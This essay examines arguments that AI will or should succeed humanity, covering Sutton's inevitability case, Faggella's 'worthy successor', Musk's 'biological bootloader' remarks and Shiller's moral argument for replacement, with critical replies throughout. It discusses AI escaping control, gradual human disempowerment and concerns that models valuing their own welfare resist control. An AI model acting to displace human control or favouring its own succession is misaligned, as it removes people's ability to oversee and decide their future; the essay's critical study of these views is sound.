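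TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), published in December, reports that Suleyman has since raised another objection, calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This could be true whether or not the models have any welfare. If they do, the danger would be a reason not to build them, but it would not justify ignoring their welfare once they existed. His objection also has less force against Anthropic's ban than against teaching models to value themselves, because a rule for customers can work without the models knowing about it.

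### Proofs without understanding

Even a machine that threatened nobody's wages and had no feelings could produce the wrong kind of success. The clearest case so far is mathematics, where the argument goes like this:

1. People do some kinds of work partly to develop understanding, judgement and the ability to ask new questions.
2. In the past, they could rarely get the results without developing these abilities, so the results were good evidence of them.
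3. AI can produce the results without anyone developing the abilities.
4. So people who pursue the results alone may get more of them and lose what the work was for.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, issued a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They thought that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming mathematics.

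The medallists argued that mathematicians used to discuss a new solution in talks, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until a textbook could present it to students. They also set students problems mainly to develop the students' skills. AI companies, in contrast, often rush to announce results without properly explaining the new ideas or crediting the old ones. The medallists feared that if no mathematicians were willing to take up AI's ideas, people would stop passing mathematics on to one another.

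One of them, June Huh, told the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 that learning to prove theorems, write papers or make art develops judgement, taste and patience. He wants people to avoid accidentally giving up the abilities that the work was supposed to develop, though he does not want to preserve every profession as it is. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot are a small example of what he fears.

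By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the medallist Terence Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Another group, the Association for Human Mathematics, had started that same week. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the group's response to the companies' efforts: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done".

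OpenAI's answer went beyond the $5 million. On 26 October it published three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to turn the data into understanding. In doing so, OpenAI concedes the medallists' main point, that having a proof is different from understanding it. The plan may also repair some of the damage from hurried announcements. But the machine still finds the proof, and mathematicians then work out what it did. Whether that develops the same abilities as finding the proof is an open question, although Go players did improve by studying moves that a machine had found.

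Some mathematicians reject the claim that understanding is the goal. Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematics is in crisis. AI has removed one of the main motives for his own research group, which studies how people find proofs so that computers can do it too. But he thinks that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among those who might take the declaration to mean that they have the wrong temperament.

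Gowers also gives a good example of what an attempt at a problem can teach. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a third cube, and likewise for all higher powers. He wrote down cubes and subtracted each from the next:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- differences again: 6, 6

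He found that the *n*th powers always end in a row of the same number, *n*! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which is 6 for cubes). He never proved it, but discovering the pattern himself helped him understand polynomials much better years later.

The story supports the medallists' view of what problems are for. It also suggests a limit to their fears. Gowers didn't know that the mathematician Leonhard Euler had proved the theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier. A problem that someone else has solved can still teach a child who works on it, and most school exercises depend on this. AI makes it easier to look up the answer, and it takes away the hope of being first. That hope probably matters more to a doctoral student, who needs a new result to start a career, than to a child.

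Two other critics replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but blames universities as well as companies. Universities have always rewarded people for producing papers, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what universities chose to reward. This is a fair criticism, and universities could act on it by giving as much credit for explaining a machine's proof as for finding a new one. The doctoral student would then still have a career to hope for.

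Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". Mathematicians already use theorems they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He also points out that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody now regrets that satellite navigation does it for us.

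The comparison with longitude assumes that mathematicians want theorems the way sailors wanted to know where they were, by any method that worked, and the medallists deny this. The classification is a better precedent, but people wrote its proof, so somebody had presumably understood each part. With a machine's proof, mathematicians may have to start without understanding any part. Nguyen could still be right that they will manage to understand it, and AI may help by explaining the proofs it produces.

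### Whose purpose

The same AI can serve some people's purposes and defeat others'. If an AI proves a theorem that leads to better medical scans, a patient gets an earlier diagnosis and has no reason to care whether anyone understands the proof. The hospital can treat more people. But a mathematician who had spent ten years on the theorem may feel that AI has taken away the best part of her work, and a radiologist may worry about her job.

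Scientists are divided too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT, and 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. OpenAI employs or pays all three researchers, and scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan were probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. Even so, many scientists clearly want faster results. When they were exploring new directions, they often asked the AI what to investigate, which hands over part of an ability that Huh especially wants people to keep. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment may accept this, while one who went into science to satisfy her own curiosity may not. Plenty of scientists want both faster results and the chance to satisfy their curiosity.

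The conflict between firms and workers is sharper, because a firm can save money by making a worker unnecessary. If the purpose of AI is cheaper labour, a machine that replaces her fulfils it. Customers may gain as well, and most of them are workers elsewhere. Society can therefore fall into Brynjolfsson's trap without anyone acting against their immediate interests, which is why he looked to taxes and public policy to avoid it.

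Some AI developers never had the purpose that critics say human-like AI defeats. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, whom Brynjolfsson quotes, called for a focused effort to build human-level AI while accepting that it would allow most paid tasks to be automated. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits the company to ensuring that it benefits all of humanity. Outperforming workers is therefore part of the company's stated aim, but the Turing Trap would defeat its promise that everyone benefits.

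## What it means for AI to succeed humanity

An AI that outperforms people at most paid work could still leave them deciding what the work is for. Succession goes further, because AI would take over humanity's position in the world as well. People who discuss it often run three claims together:

- AI will take humanity's place. This is a forecast.
- AI would be humanity's heir, because something of ours would pass to it. This describes the relation between the two.
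- It would be good if this happened. This is a value judgement.

None of these claims follows from another. An invader can take over a country without being its heir, and someone can expect AI to succeed humanity and dread it. But people easily treat evidence for one claim as support for the rest, partly because they leave some of their premises unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments in Lex Fridman podcast interviews. Speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts outright but left 43% of their value judgements and 40% of their definitions for listeners to infer. The study closely examined disagreements about extinction, jobs and relationships, but the same habit of leaving premises unstated would explain why "AI is our heir" can sound like both a prediction and an expression of approval.

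### What Butler, Moravec and Minsky thought machines would inherit

The idea that machines could succeed humanity is older than computers. On 13 June 1863, a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*, published "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on the letter's background, recounts Butler's observation that machines had developed much faster than animals or plants. Butler wrote that people kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

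Butler predicted that machines would inherit humanity's position, which he called "the supremacy of the earth". He also expected them to surpass people in self-control, since they would feel no jealousy or greed. According to IFLScience, he thought they would have no need to destroy us. Despite these virtues, he did not welcome the prospect. His letter, which was partly a joke, ends by urging readers to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if this is already impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

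The roboticist Hans Moravec took a warmer view in *Mind Children* (1988). He pointed out that people pass on culture as well as genes, and he expected machines to become able to carry on and develop that culture without us. These machines would inherit human knowledge and creations, but no human DNA. In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), Moravec calls future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form", and says this is why they alarm him less than they do many others.

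Marvin Minsky, who co-proposed the Dartmouth project, thought robots could inherit people's own minds. In his essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" (1994), he expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies and eventually of their brains. He cited an estimate that a person stores about two bits of lasting memory per second, so a hundred years of learning would fit on a compact disc. He answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children", and on his account many of these robots would have begun as human beings.

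Moravec and Minsky both described intelligent machines as humanity's children, which makes succession sound familiar and harmless. But parents usually know roughly what sort of being their child will be, and children don't normally push their parents aside while the parents are still active. A machine could inherit all of human culture and still care about nothing that its makers cared about. Calling it a child doesn't show that it deserves the affection people feel for their children, because that depends on what the machine is like.

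### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

The best-known recent case for the forecast comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said that people should prepare for succession and stop resisting it. He set out the reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

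1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

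The first premise is true today. In an interview translated by 虎嗅网, Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, gives a similar reason for joining the race. He says no individual can stop the global competition alone, so he would rather take part than watch. But the few governments with authority over the leading developers could prevent superintelligence by agreeing on this one thing and enforcing it, even if humanity never agreed about how to run the world. Countries that agreed about little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was easier, because substitutes were available and cheating brought no great advantage, so the example shows only that narrow agreements are possible.

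Sutton also wants the first premise to remain true. NUS News reports that he has urged people to resist calls for centralised control of AI, which he thinks could become authoritarian. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes his alternative, "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different goals. Predicting a divided world is consistent with preferring one, and authoritarian control is a real danger. But if people could make the premise false by rejecting his advice, it doesn't support his claim that succession is "inevitable".

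The second premise is probably unnecessary. Developers have built very capable language models without understanding in any detail how they work, and they might reach superintelligence the same way. This makes the forecast easier to defend but weakens Sutton's description of what is coming. He calls humans, animals and plants "replicators", which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. He says AI begins an age of design, in which makers understand intelligence and can therefore change it deliberately. A superintelligence whose makers did not understand it would belong at least partly with the replicators.

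The third premise is the strongest. Patel points out that AlphaGo could beat any human at Go, yet its successor AlphaZero beat it every time, so a machine can go well past the human level without reaching a ceiling. The writer David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, rejects successionism but accepts that machines will surpass people at nearly everything that matters. No law of physics makes humans the limit of intelligence, and people who get a better machine soon want an even better one. Only a deliberate and lasting decision could stop people from building better machines, so this premise depends on the first.

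The fourth premise needs more support than Sutton gives it. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans do not rule the rest. Power among people also depends on property, law, weapons and the number of allies someone has. Sutton remarks that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and he doesn't suggest that the people who do have influence are the most intelligent. Intelligent machines could also work for people. In Restrepo's model of an economy that no longer needs workers, nearly all income goes to the people who own the computing power. If those owners kept control of their machines, power would be concentrated among fewer people, and AI would not have succeeded humanity.

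Shapiro adds that investors want to survive too, so nobody can make money from a product meant to replace humanity. He admits that AI might still replace humanity by accident, as people delegate more decisions each year. This gradual disempowerment is the best support for Sutton's fourth premise, because it could happen without machines seizing anything or owners wanting to lose control.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion allows two possible successors, one of which is human. Some doubt that augmented humans could keep up with AI for long. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* recalls that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster with a chess program could beat the program alone, but that the human now adds nothing. It argues that by the time people can merge with AI, merging would only slightly narrow AI's lead. This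 fits the experiments in which people worsened the decisions of a machine that outperformed them. But a grandmaster and a chess program are separate, so someone whose own brain had been changed might be a different case, though nobody has observed one yet.

Sutton's argument also doesn't say when succession would happen. It is easier to defend calling succession "inevitable" over a million years than over a century, and people deciding what to do about AI in the next decade would need to know which timescale he means. His premises make some form of succession a serious possibility, and perhaps a likely one if nobody tries to prevent it.

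### From "will" to "should"

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton describes AI as an inevitable stage in the universe's development and concludes that people should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The argument needs a further premise, since people do not welcome everything they can't prevent. Death is inevitable, and most people still try to postpone it. At most, inevitability makes resistance pointless, which would be a reason for resignation rather than pride.

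Sutton gives Patel two separate reasons for pride. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves, and building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. The second is his account of four great stages of the universe, in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to designed beings. The first reason would justify pride in the science even if the machines never gained any power. The second assumes that later stages are better, because from the point of view of the universe, merely coming later would be no reason to be pleased.

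Patel accepted the forecast that AI will succeed humanity but resisted welcoming it. Sutton said that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think things are now, and that he thinks they are "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone living in Russia under the tsar might have agreed that the country needed change, but should have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton's dissatisfaction is a reason to be open to change, but it isn't evidence of whether AI would make things better or worse, and he agrees that either is possible.

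Sutton also told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AI as our offspring or as something alien and horrifying. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He suggested teaching AI to be honest and to refuse to do harm, as parents teach children whose careers they can't plan. Sutton doubted that people share universal values to teach, but he liked the idea of giving AI general principles and added that change should be voluntary.

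This last condition is hard to combine with the rest of his argument. A change that nobody can stop isn't voluntary for the people who object to it. Sutton thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, but a developer who builds humanity's successor without asking other people is also deciding the future for them.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast on the subject, begins with a value judgement rather than inferring that AI should succeed humanity from the prediction that it will. He thinks that some possible successors would be good and others terrible, and that people should work out the difference before they build one. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

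Faggella argues that a successor must be conscious, because without experience its achievements would matter to nobody. An AI that turned the galaxy into a giant calculator but felt nothing would not qualify. The successor must also have autopoiesis, literally "self-creation", by which he means that it keeps developing new powers and new forms of value. This rules out a contented machine that never changed. He calls the total stock of such powers "potentia".

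Developers could observe whether a machine keeps gaining abilities, but they have no comparable test for the other criterion, consciousness. People could therefore accept a successor that keeps gaining abilities but lacks the consciousness that makes those abilities matter, and discover the mistake too late or never. Taken literally, the two criteria would also admit a conscious being that suffered constantly or enjoyed cruelty. Faggella talks about experiences of bliss, so he presumably wants to exclude such beings, but that would require a third criterion about what sort of experience the successor has and how it treats others.

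Faggella's guests interpret the idea of AI succeeding humanity in different ways. The title of his episode with the British cosmologist Martin Rees summarises Rees's position as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", but nobody can yet check whether an AI is conscious. The title of his episode with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, names a wiser civilisation powered by AI as the successor. Such a civilisation could include people.

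Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by journalist Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. When former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

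They disagreed with each other too. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that he wanted people to merge with AI, although only a select group would make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. His idea of inheritance is close to Moravec's, but it requires much less of humanity to carry over. Libraries also preserve what people wrote, and few people would think humanity had survived if only its libraries remained.

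Samuel objects that value "is always value to someone", so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humanity could be worth less than its replacement. Faggella could reply that a conscious AI would also be someone. Shiller makes the moral case for replacement more carefully.

Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an event about the worthy successor. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on a Wall Street Journal essay that calls people with this view the "cheerful apocalyptics". These reports show that some people in the industry hold the view, but not how many. The event's guests are bound to be unusually interested in the subject, and some may have come to argue, as Carson did.

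### Musk's biological bootloader

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page wanted to let digital minds take over and, according to Vox, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. By October 2026, many people thought Musk had changed sides.

Elon Musk has long compared humanity to a bootloader. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts up. It loads the operating system and then stops running, though the computer doesn't necessarily delete it. In August 2014, Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and called it unfortunate that this was increasingly probable. In April 2025, he repeated the forecast without the regret. By 5 October 2026, his forecast had hardly changed, but he seemed to approve of it, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would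 be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some reactions to the post. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying and concluded that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) more cautiously reported that Musk had recast his old warning while still voicing concern about AI safety. Musk may also have meant only that, if humanity does turn out to be a bootloader, spreading intelligence through space would be better than failing to, just as a person can call a peaceful death a good one without wanting to die.

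According to 虎嗅网's translation of an interview broadcast on 20 October, Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he expects people to lose control completely once machines are vastly more intelligent. He thinks a superintelligence would treat us roughly as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling us. He wants developers to build curiosity and a commitment to truth into AI, so that it will find human civilisation worth preserving.

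The interview counts against the claim that Musk wants people to die out. But he does expect AI to replace humanity as the main holder of power, which is succession even if every human survives, so his critics were right about that much. His comparison with chimpanzees is also less comforting than he seems to intend. Chimpanzees are endangered, and they need reserves largely because people have destroyed so much of their forest.

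### Why the idea spreads among AI developers

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but in his 2025 essay he mostly sets aside whether it is true and asks why it spreads. He begins with the discomfort of building AI. Most developers know the argument that much more powerful minds might escape human control, but they keep making AI more powerful, and almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect and extinction a dreadful one, and both conflict with the belief, learned over centuries, that technological progress is good.

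Ideas that relieve this discomfort have an advantage whether or not they are true. A developer who believes that AI is humanity's rightful heir can go on working, feel heroic and expect a good future. Kulveit argues that people can assemble such ideologies from what is already available: contempt for human failings, Moravec's "mind children", the belief that history moves in one direction, and the argument that preferring humans to machines is a form of bigotry. He expects the pressure to be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI. He also says other justifications are more common, such as the belief that it is better for good people to build advanced AI first.

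One reader replied in the comments that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write nearly the same essay about the AI safety movement, since people worried about AI can also feel heroic. The general point is correct, because a belief's origin doesn't refute it. Sutton's fourth premise would be just as strong or weak if he had adopted it for comfort. Kulveit had already acknowledged this and included a short list of direct counter-arguments in an appendix. One is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would require force or trickery.

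If Kulveit is right that developers would find successionism attractive even if it were false, its popularity among them is no reason for anyone else to believe it. But he offers no survey showing that the idea is more common among developers than elsewhere, or that it makes them feel better. Butler had the idea without developing AI, so discomfort about developing AI can at most explain why it has spread recently.

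### Transformed humans and separate machines

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that talk of successionism draws attention to only part of the problem. Torres distinguishes people who want separate, autonomous AIs to displace us from people who want to become something else themselves, by enhancing their bodies or moving their minds into computers. The second group often rejects AI successionism, but Torres argues that its plans would also eliminate our biological species. In Torres's view, journalists who write only about the first group give readers the false impression that nobody else in Silicon Valley favours human extinction.

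The distinction is useful, but much of the history of the idea blurs it. Minsky's robots would include former humans, Sutton's conclusion covers both AI and augmented people, and Samuel found both groups at the same party. A critic who objects only to separate machines might not notice that the biologist's plan would also leave most people behind.

Torres claims more about particular people than the evidence supports. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for example, has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but argues that "posthumans" would run everything and that ordinary humans would use up resources the posthumans wanted, so we would not last long.

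That is a forecast about what posthumans would do, and Amodei could wish for longer lives and better minds without wanting it to come true. The forecast rests on the assumption that powerful beings get rid of whatever is useless to them. People have often done so, but Shapiro points out that they also protect many other forms of life, including some that are useless to them.

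## The moral argument for replacing humanity, and the objections

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once people can build beings who would live much better lives than humans do, humanity should choose to die out and leave the world to them. Nearly everyone would condemn a successor that killed people off because it had no use for them, but it is harder to say what would be wrong with a voluntary replacement in which the successors harmed nobody. Shiller relies mainly on the common belief that the present generation owes something to later ones. He does not need Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable or Faggella's "potentia".

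### Shiller's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way.
2. They will be able to do so without passing on humanity's vices and frailties.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
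4. Resources are finite, and those that support human lives could support artificial lives that are much better and use less.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So, once such beings are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

Shiller mostly takes the first premise for granted, but he sketches an argument for it. If neurons control what people do, and artificial parts can do the work of neurons, engineers could build a being that behaves like a person. We already credit other animals with experiences because their behaviour and the processes behind it resemble ours, and he thinks we would feel pressure to credit such a machine with experiences too.

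He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made life pleasant. People age, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly, and an engineer would have no reason to copy any of this. The premise looks harder to satisfy now than it did in 2017, because developers train language models on human writing, which reflects human faults. But the thesis applies only once people can design such beings well, so this difficulty would delay when it applies but not refute it.

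The argument's moral force depends mostly on its third premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it with a more familiar principle, that people should not make themselves better off when the harm to future generations would be far greater. Climate change is an example. Energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. The people who suffer in a hotter world might never have existed under a different policy, so the policy that led to that world hasn't made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people still think that policy is wrong.

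Shiller argues that if the policy is wrong, it must be because adopting it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, not because it lowers any particular person's well-being. It then makes little difference whether we call this harming the future or failing to benefit it. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the distant future, so if only harms counted, such policies would be wrong however much good they did.

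This second point shows that benefits to future people can make up for harms to them, but not that people must make sacrifices to produce benefits when there is no harm to make up for. The first point is stronger. A critic could answer that people wrong future people only if they make the future worse than it was already going to be, but Shiller doubts that the future has any such set course when so much depends on what people choose.

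Shiller claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, and he leaves open whether refusing to be replaced would be wrong. He rules out forcing the change on living people, and he doesn't say that anyone should lose the right to have children. Humanity could go extinct without anyone committing suicide if people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or if each generation was much smaller than the last.

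### Shiller's own three objections

Shiller first considers the objection that imperfection makes human lives better. Overcoming difficulties can give a life depth, and a being that got whatever it wanted might be happy but live a meaningless life. He replies that people are unlikely to have ended up with the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that being out of debt will mean more later. If obstacles, failure or even death improve a life, designers could include them in the right amounts.

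The next objection is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to start over than to repair human bodies, which weren't designed to be repaired. Even perfected humans would need food, space and belongings, and people have already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. This reply depends heavily on the fourth premise, because if people could become as happy as the artificial beings and use as few resources, Shiller's argument would give no reason to replace them.

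A final objection is that humanity might add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, that humanity has itself destroyed a great deal of natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He adds that the remaining land could return to nature. This fits badly with a footnote in which he finds it about as plausible that people should eliminate all animal life on Earth, to end the suffering of wild animals and free more resources.

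He also allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. So his argument depends less on extinction than on transferring nearly all resources to artificial beings.

Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false, and he invites them to say which. Critics could reject several of these assumptions using the objections below, most of which come from philosophers who were not responding to him.

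### Ten human lives or twenty artificial ones

Suppose that a society has 100 units of resources for the next generation.

| | Cost of a life | Welfare of a life | Number of lives | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Artificial beings | 5 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

If the artificial beings are certain to be conscious, replacement produces a total welfare of 200, two and a half times the 80 produced without it. If they have only a probability *p* of being conscious, and no welfare if they are not, the expected total from replacement is 200*p*, which is higher than 80 only if *p* is above 0.4.

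The threshold depends on the resources each life needs as well as on happiness. If an artificial life needed 10 units, as a human one does, *p* would have to exceed 0.8. If it needed half a unit, the same resources would support 200 artificial beings with a total welfare of 2,000, and *p* would only have to exceed 0.04. A society that followed this arithmetic would give up ten lives it knew to be good even if there were a nearly 96% chance that nobody would ever feel anything again.

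Half of the artificial total comes from having twice as many lives. Counting these extra lives assumes the Total View, which ranks outcomes solely by the sum of the value in them, as Torres (2025) explains in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Shiller doesn't commit to this view, and his argument could work without it. Ten artificial lives would have a total welfare of 100, compared with 80 for ten human lives, and would use half the resources. But without the extra lives, the threshold for *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

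The Total View could also favour replacing the artificial beings. Suppose engineers could make a barely contented being, with a welfare of 1, using a quarter of a unit. The 100 units would support 400 of them, with a total welfare of 400, so the same reasoning would favour replacing the happy successors with these beings, whose lives would be hardly worth living. In *A good exit*, a paper about how our species should end, Handfield lists this "repugnant conclusion" among the absurd implications of theories that treat additional good lives as valuable.

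The example also assumes that one scale can measure both kinds of life, that the change itself causes no loss, that humanity has no value beyond the welfare of its members, and that conscious machines would be happy. The last assumption matters a good deal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the machines are happy, a 10% chance that they suffer as intensely as they would have enjoyed life, and a 40% chance that they feel nothing. The expected total is 100 − 20 = 80, which is no better than keeping humans, even though there is a 60% chance that the machines are conscious.

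### A society with nobody to enjoy it

These thresholds are useful only to someone who can estimate *p*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society with great economic and technological achievements but no one who could benefit from them. Such a society might look just like Shiller's utopia from the outside.

Shiller calls scepticism about artificial minds very reasonable, especially the view that nobody could ever know whether people had created one. Jesse Prinz, in a paper cited in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that people could never confirm that an allegedly conscious computer was conscious, so they should remain agnostic. Shiller answers that such doubts don't affect the moral question, and that anyone who relies on them may have to reconsider as the science improves.

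He is right that the doubt doesn't refute his argument, but it is a good reason not to act on it yet, because people can't undo their own extinction. If *p* is 0.5, immediate replacement has an expected total of 100 in each generation. If one generation of research could settle the question, people could wait and replace themselves only if the answer was yes. The generation that waited would have a total of 80, which is 20 less than with immediate replacement, but each later generation would have an expected total of 140 (the average of 200 and 80), which is 40 more.

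If Prinz is right, though, research will never settle the question and waiting will gain nothing. People could then share the resources with artificial beings. Five humans and ten artificial beings would have a total welfare of 140 if the machines were conscious and 40 if they were not. At *p* = 0.5 the expected total is 90, compared with 100 for full replacement, but sharing avoids any risk of a world without experience. Only someone who cared about nothing except expected totals would think the extra 10 was worth that risk.

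Doubts about consciousness matter less if humanity is going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça proposed creating artificial successors to preserve some human values if the Earth became uninhabitable. Without successors, total well-being would then be zero, so even a small chance that they would be happy and conscious could justify creating them. Erler's (2024) commentary on the proposal, *AI Successors Worth Creating*, raises the concern that people might accept extinction as inevitable too quickly when they should be trying to prevent it. Lavazza and Vilaça still think such successors would be worth creating, but not in order to hasten the end of an imperfect humanity.

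### Loyalty to one's own kind

Someone certain that machines could be conscious might still not want them to replace people. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this attitude in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who understood humanity well and concluded that things would go better without it. He thought the right question to ask anyone tempted to agree with them would be "Which side are you on?"

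In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery (2025) applies a similar thought to AI. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. But she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people.

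Critics call such a preference speciesism, a bias towards one's own species that resembles racism. Shiller similarly compares attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own sex, subculture or race. Panickssery's appeal to biology is a weak defence against the charge of speciesism. One reader replied that he also had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it.

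Her family example is also harsher than Shiller's proposal, which involves no killing or forced sterilisation. A closer comparison would be a family whose members have no biological children and leave everything to adopted ones. Some relatives might find that sad, but few would think it monstrous.

A better defence is that loyalty doesn't require a low opinion of anyone else. A mother who feeds her own child first need not believe that other children matter less. Racists treat existing people worse than they deserve, whereas artificial beings that nobody has created are not missing anything. So people who choose to have human children don't wrong the machines they might have built instead. Once such machines existed, loyalty would justify much less, and it would not justify switching them off just to make room for more babies.

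This defence implies that declining replacement is permissible, but it doesn't show that replacement would be worse. Shiller could accept it, since he never insisted that people have a duty to replace themselves.

Handfield agrees that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial, meaning they depend on people's particular attachments and projects. In his model, a generation's well-being is the goods it produces and enjoys itself plus the goods it gains when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose the second kind accounts for 2 of the 8 points of welfare in a human life. If the artificial beings abandoned everything people cared about, the ten members of the last human generation would lose 20 points in total. The loss might be small if the successors kept up human science, music and institutions, because Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters more here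 than biological descent.

Even the full 20 points would be less than the 120 that replacement adds in each later generation. Partial reasons therefore can't justify keeping humanity if they are simply added to an impartial sum. They can justify it only if people are allowed to give extra weight to their own projects and descendants, as parents do with their children. Most people believe this is allowed, at least up to a point, but they rarely have to decide how much good for others they would give up.

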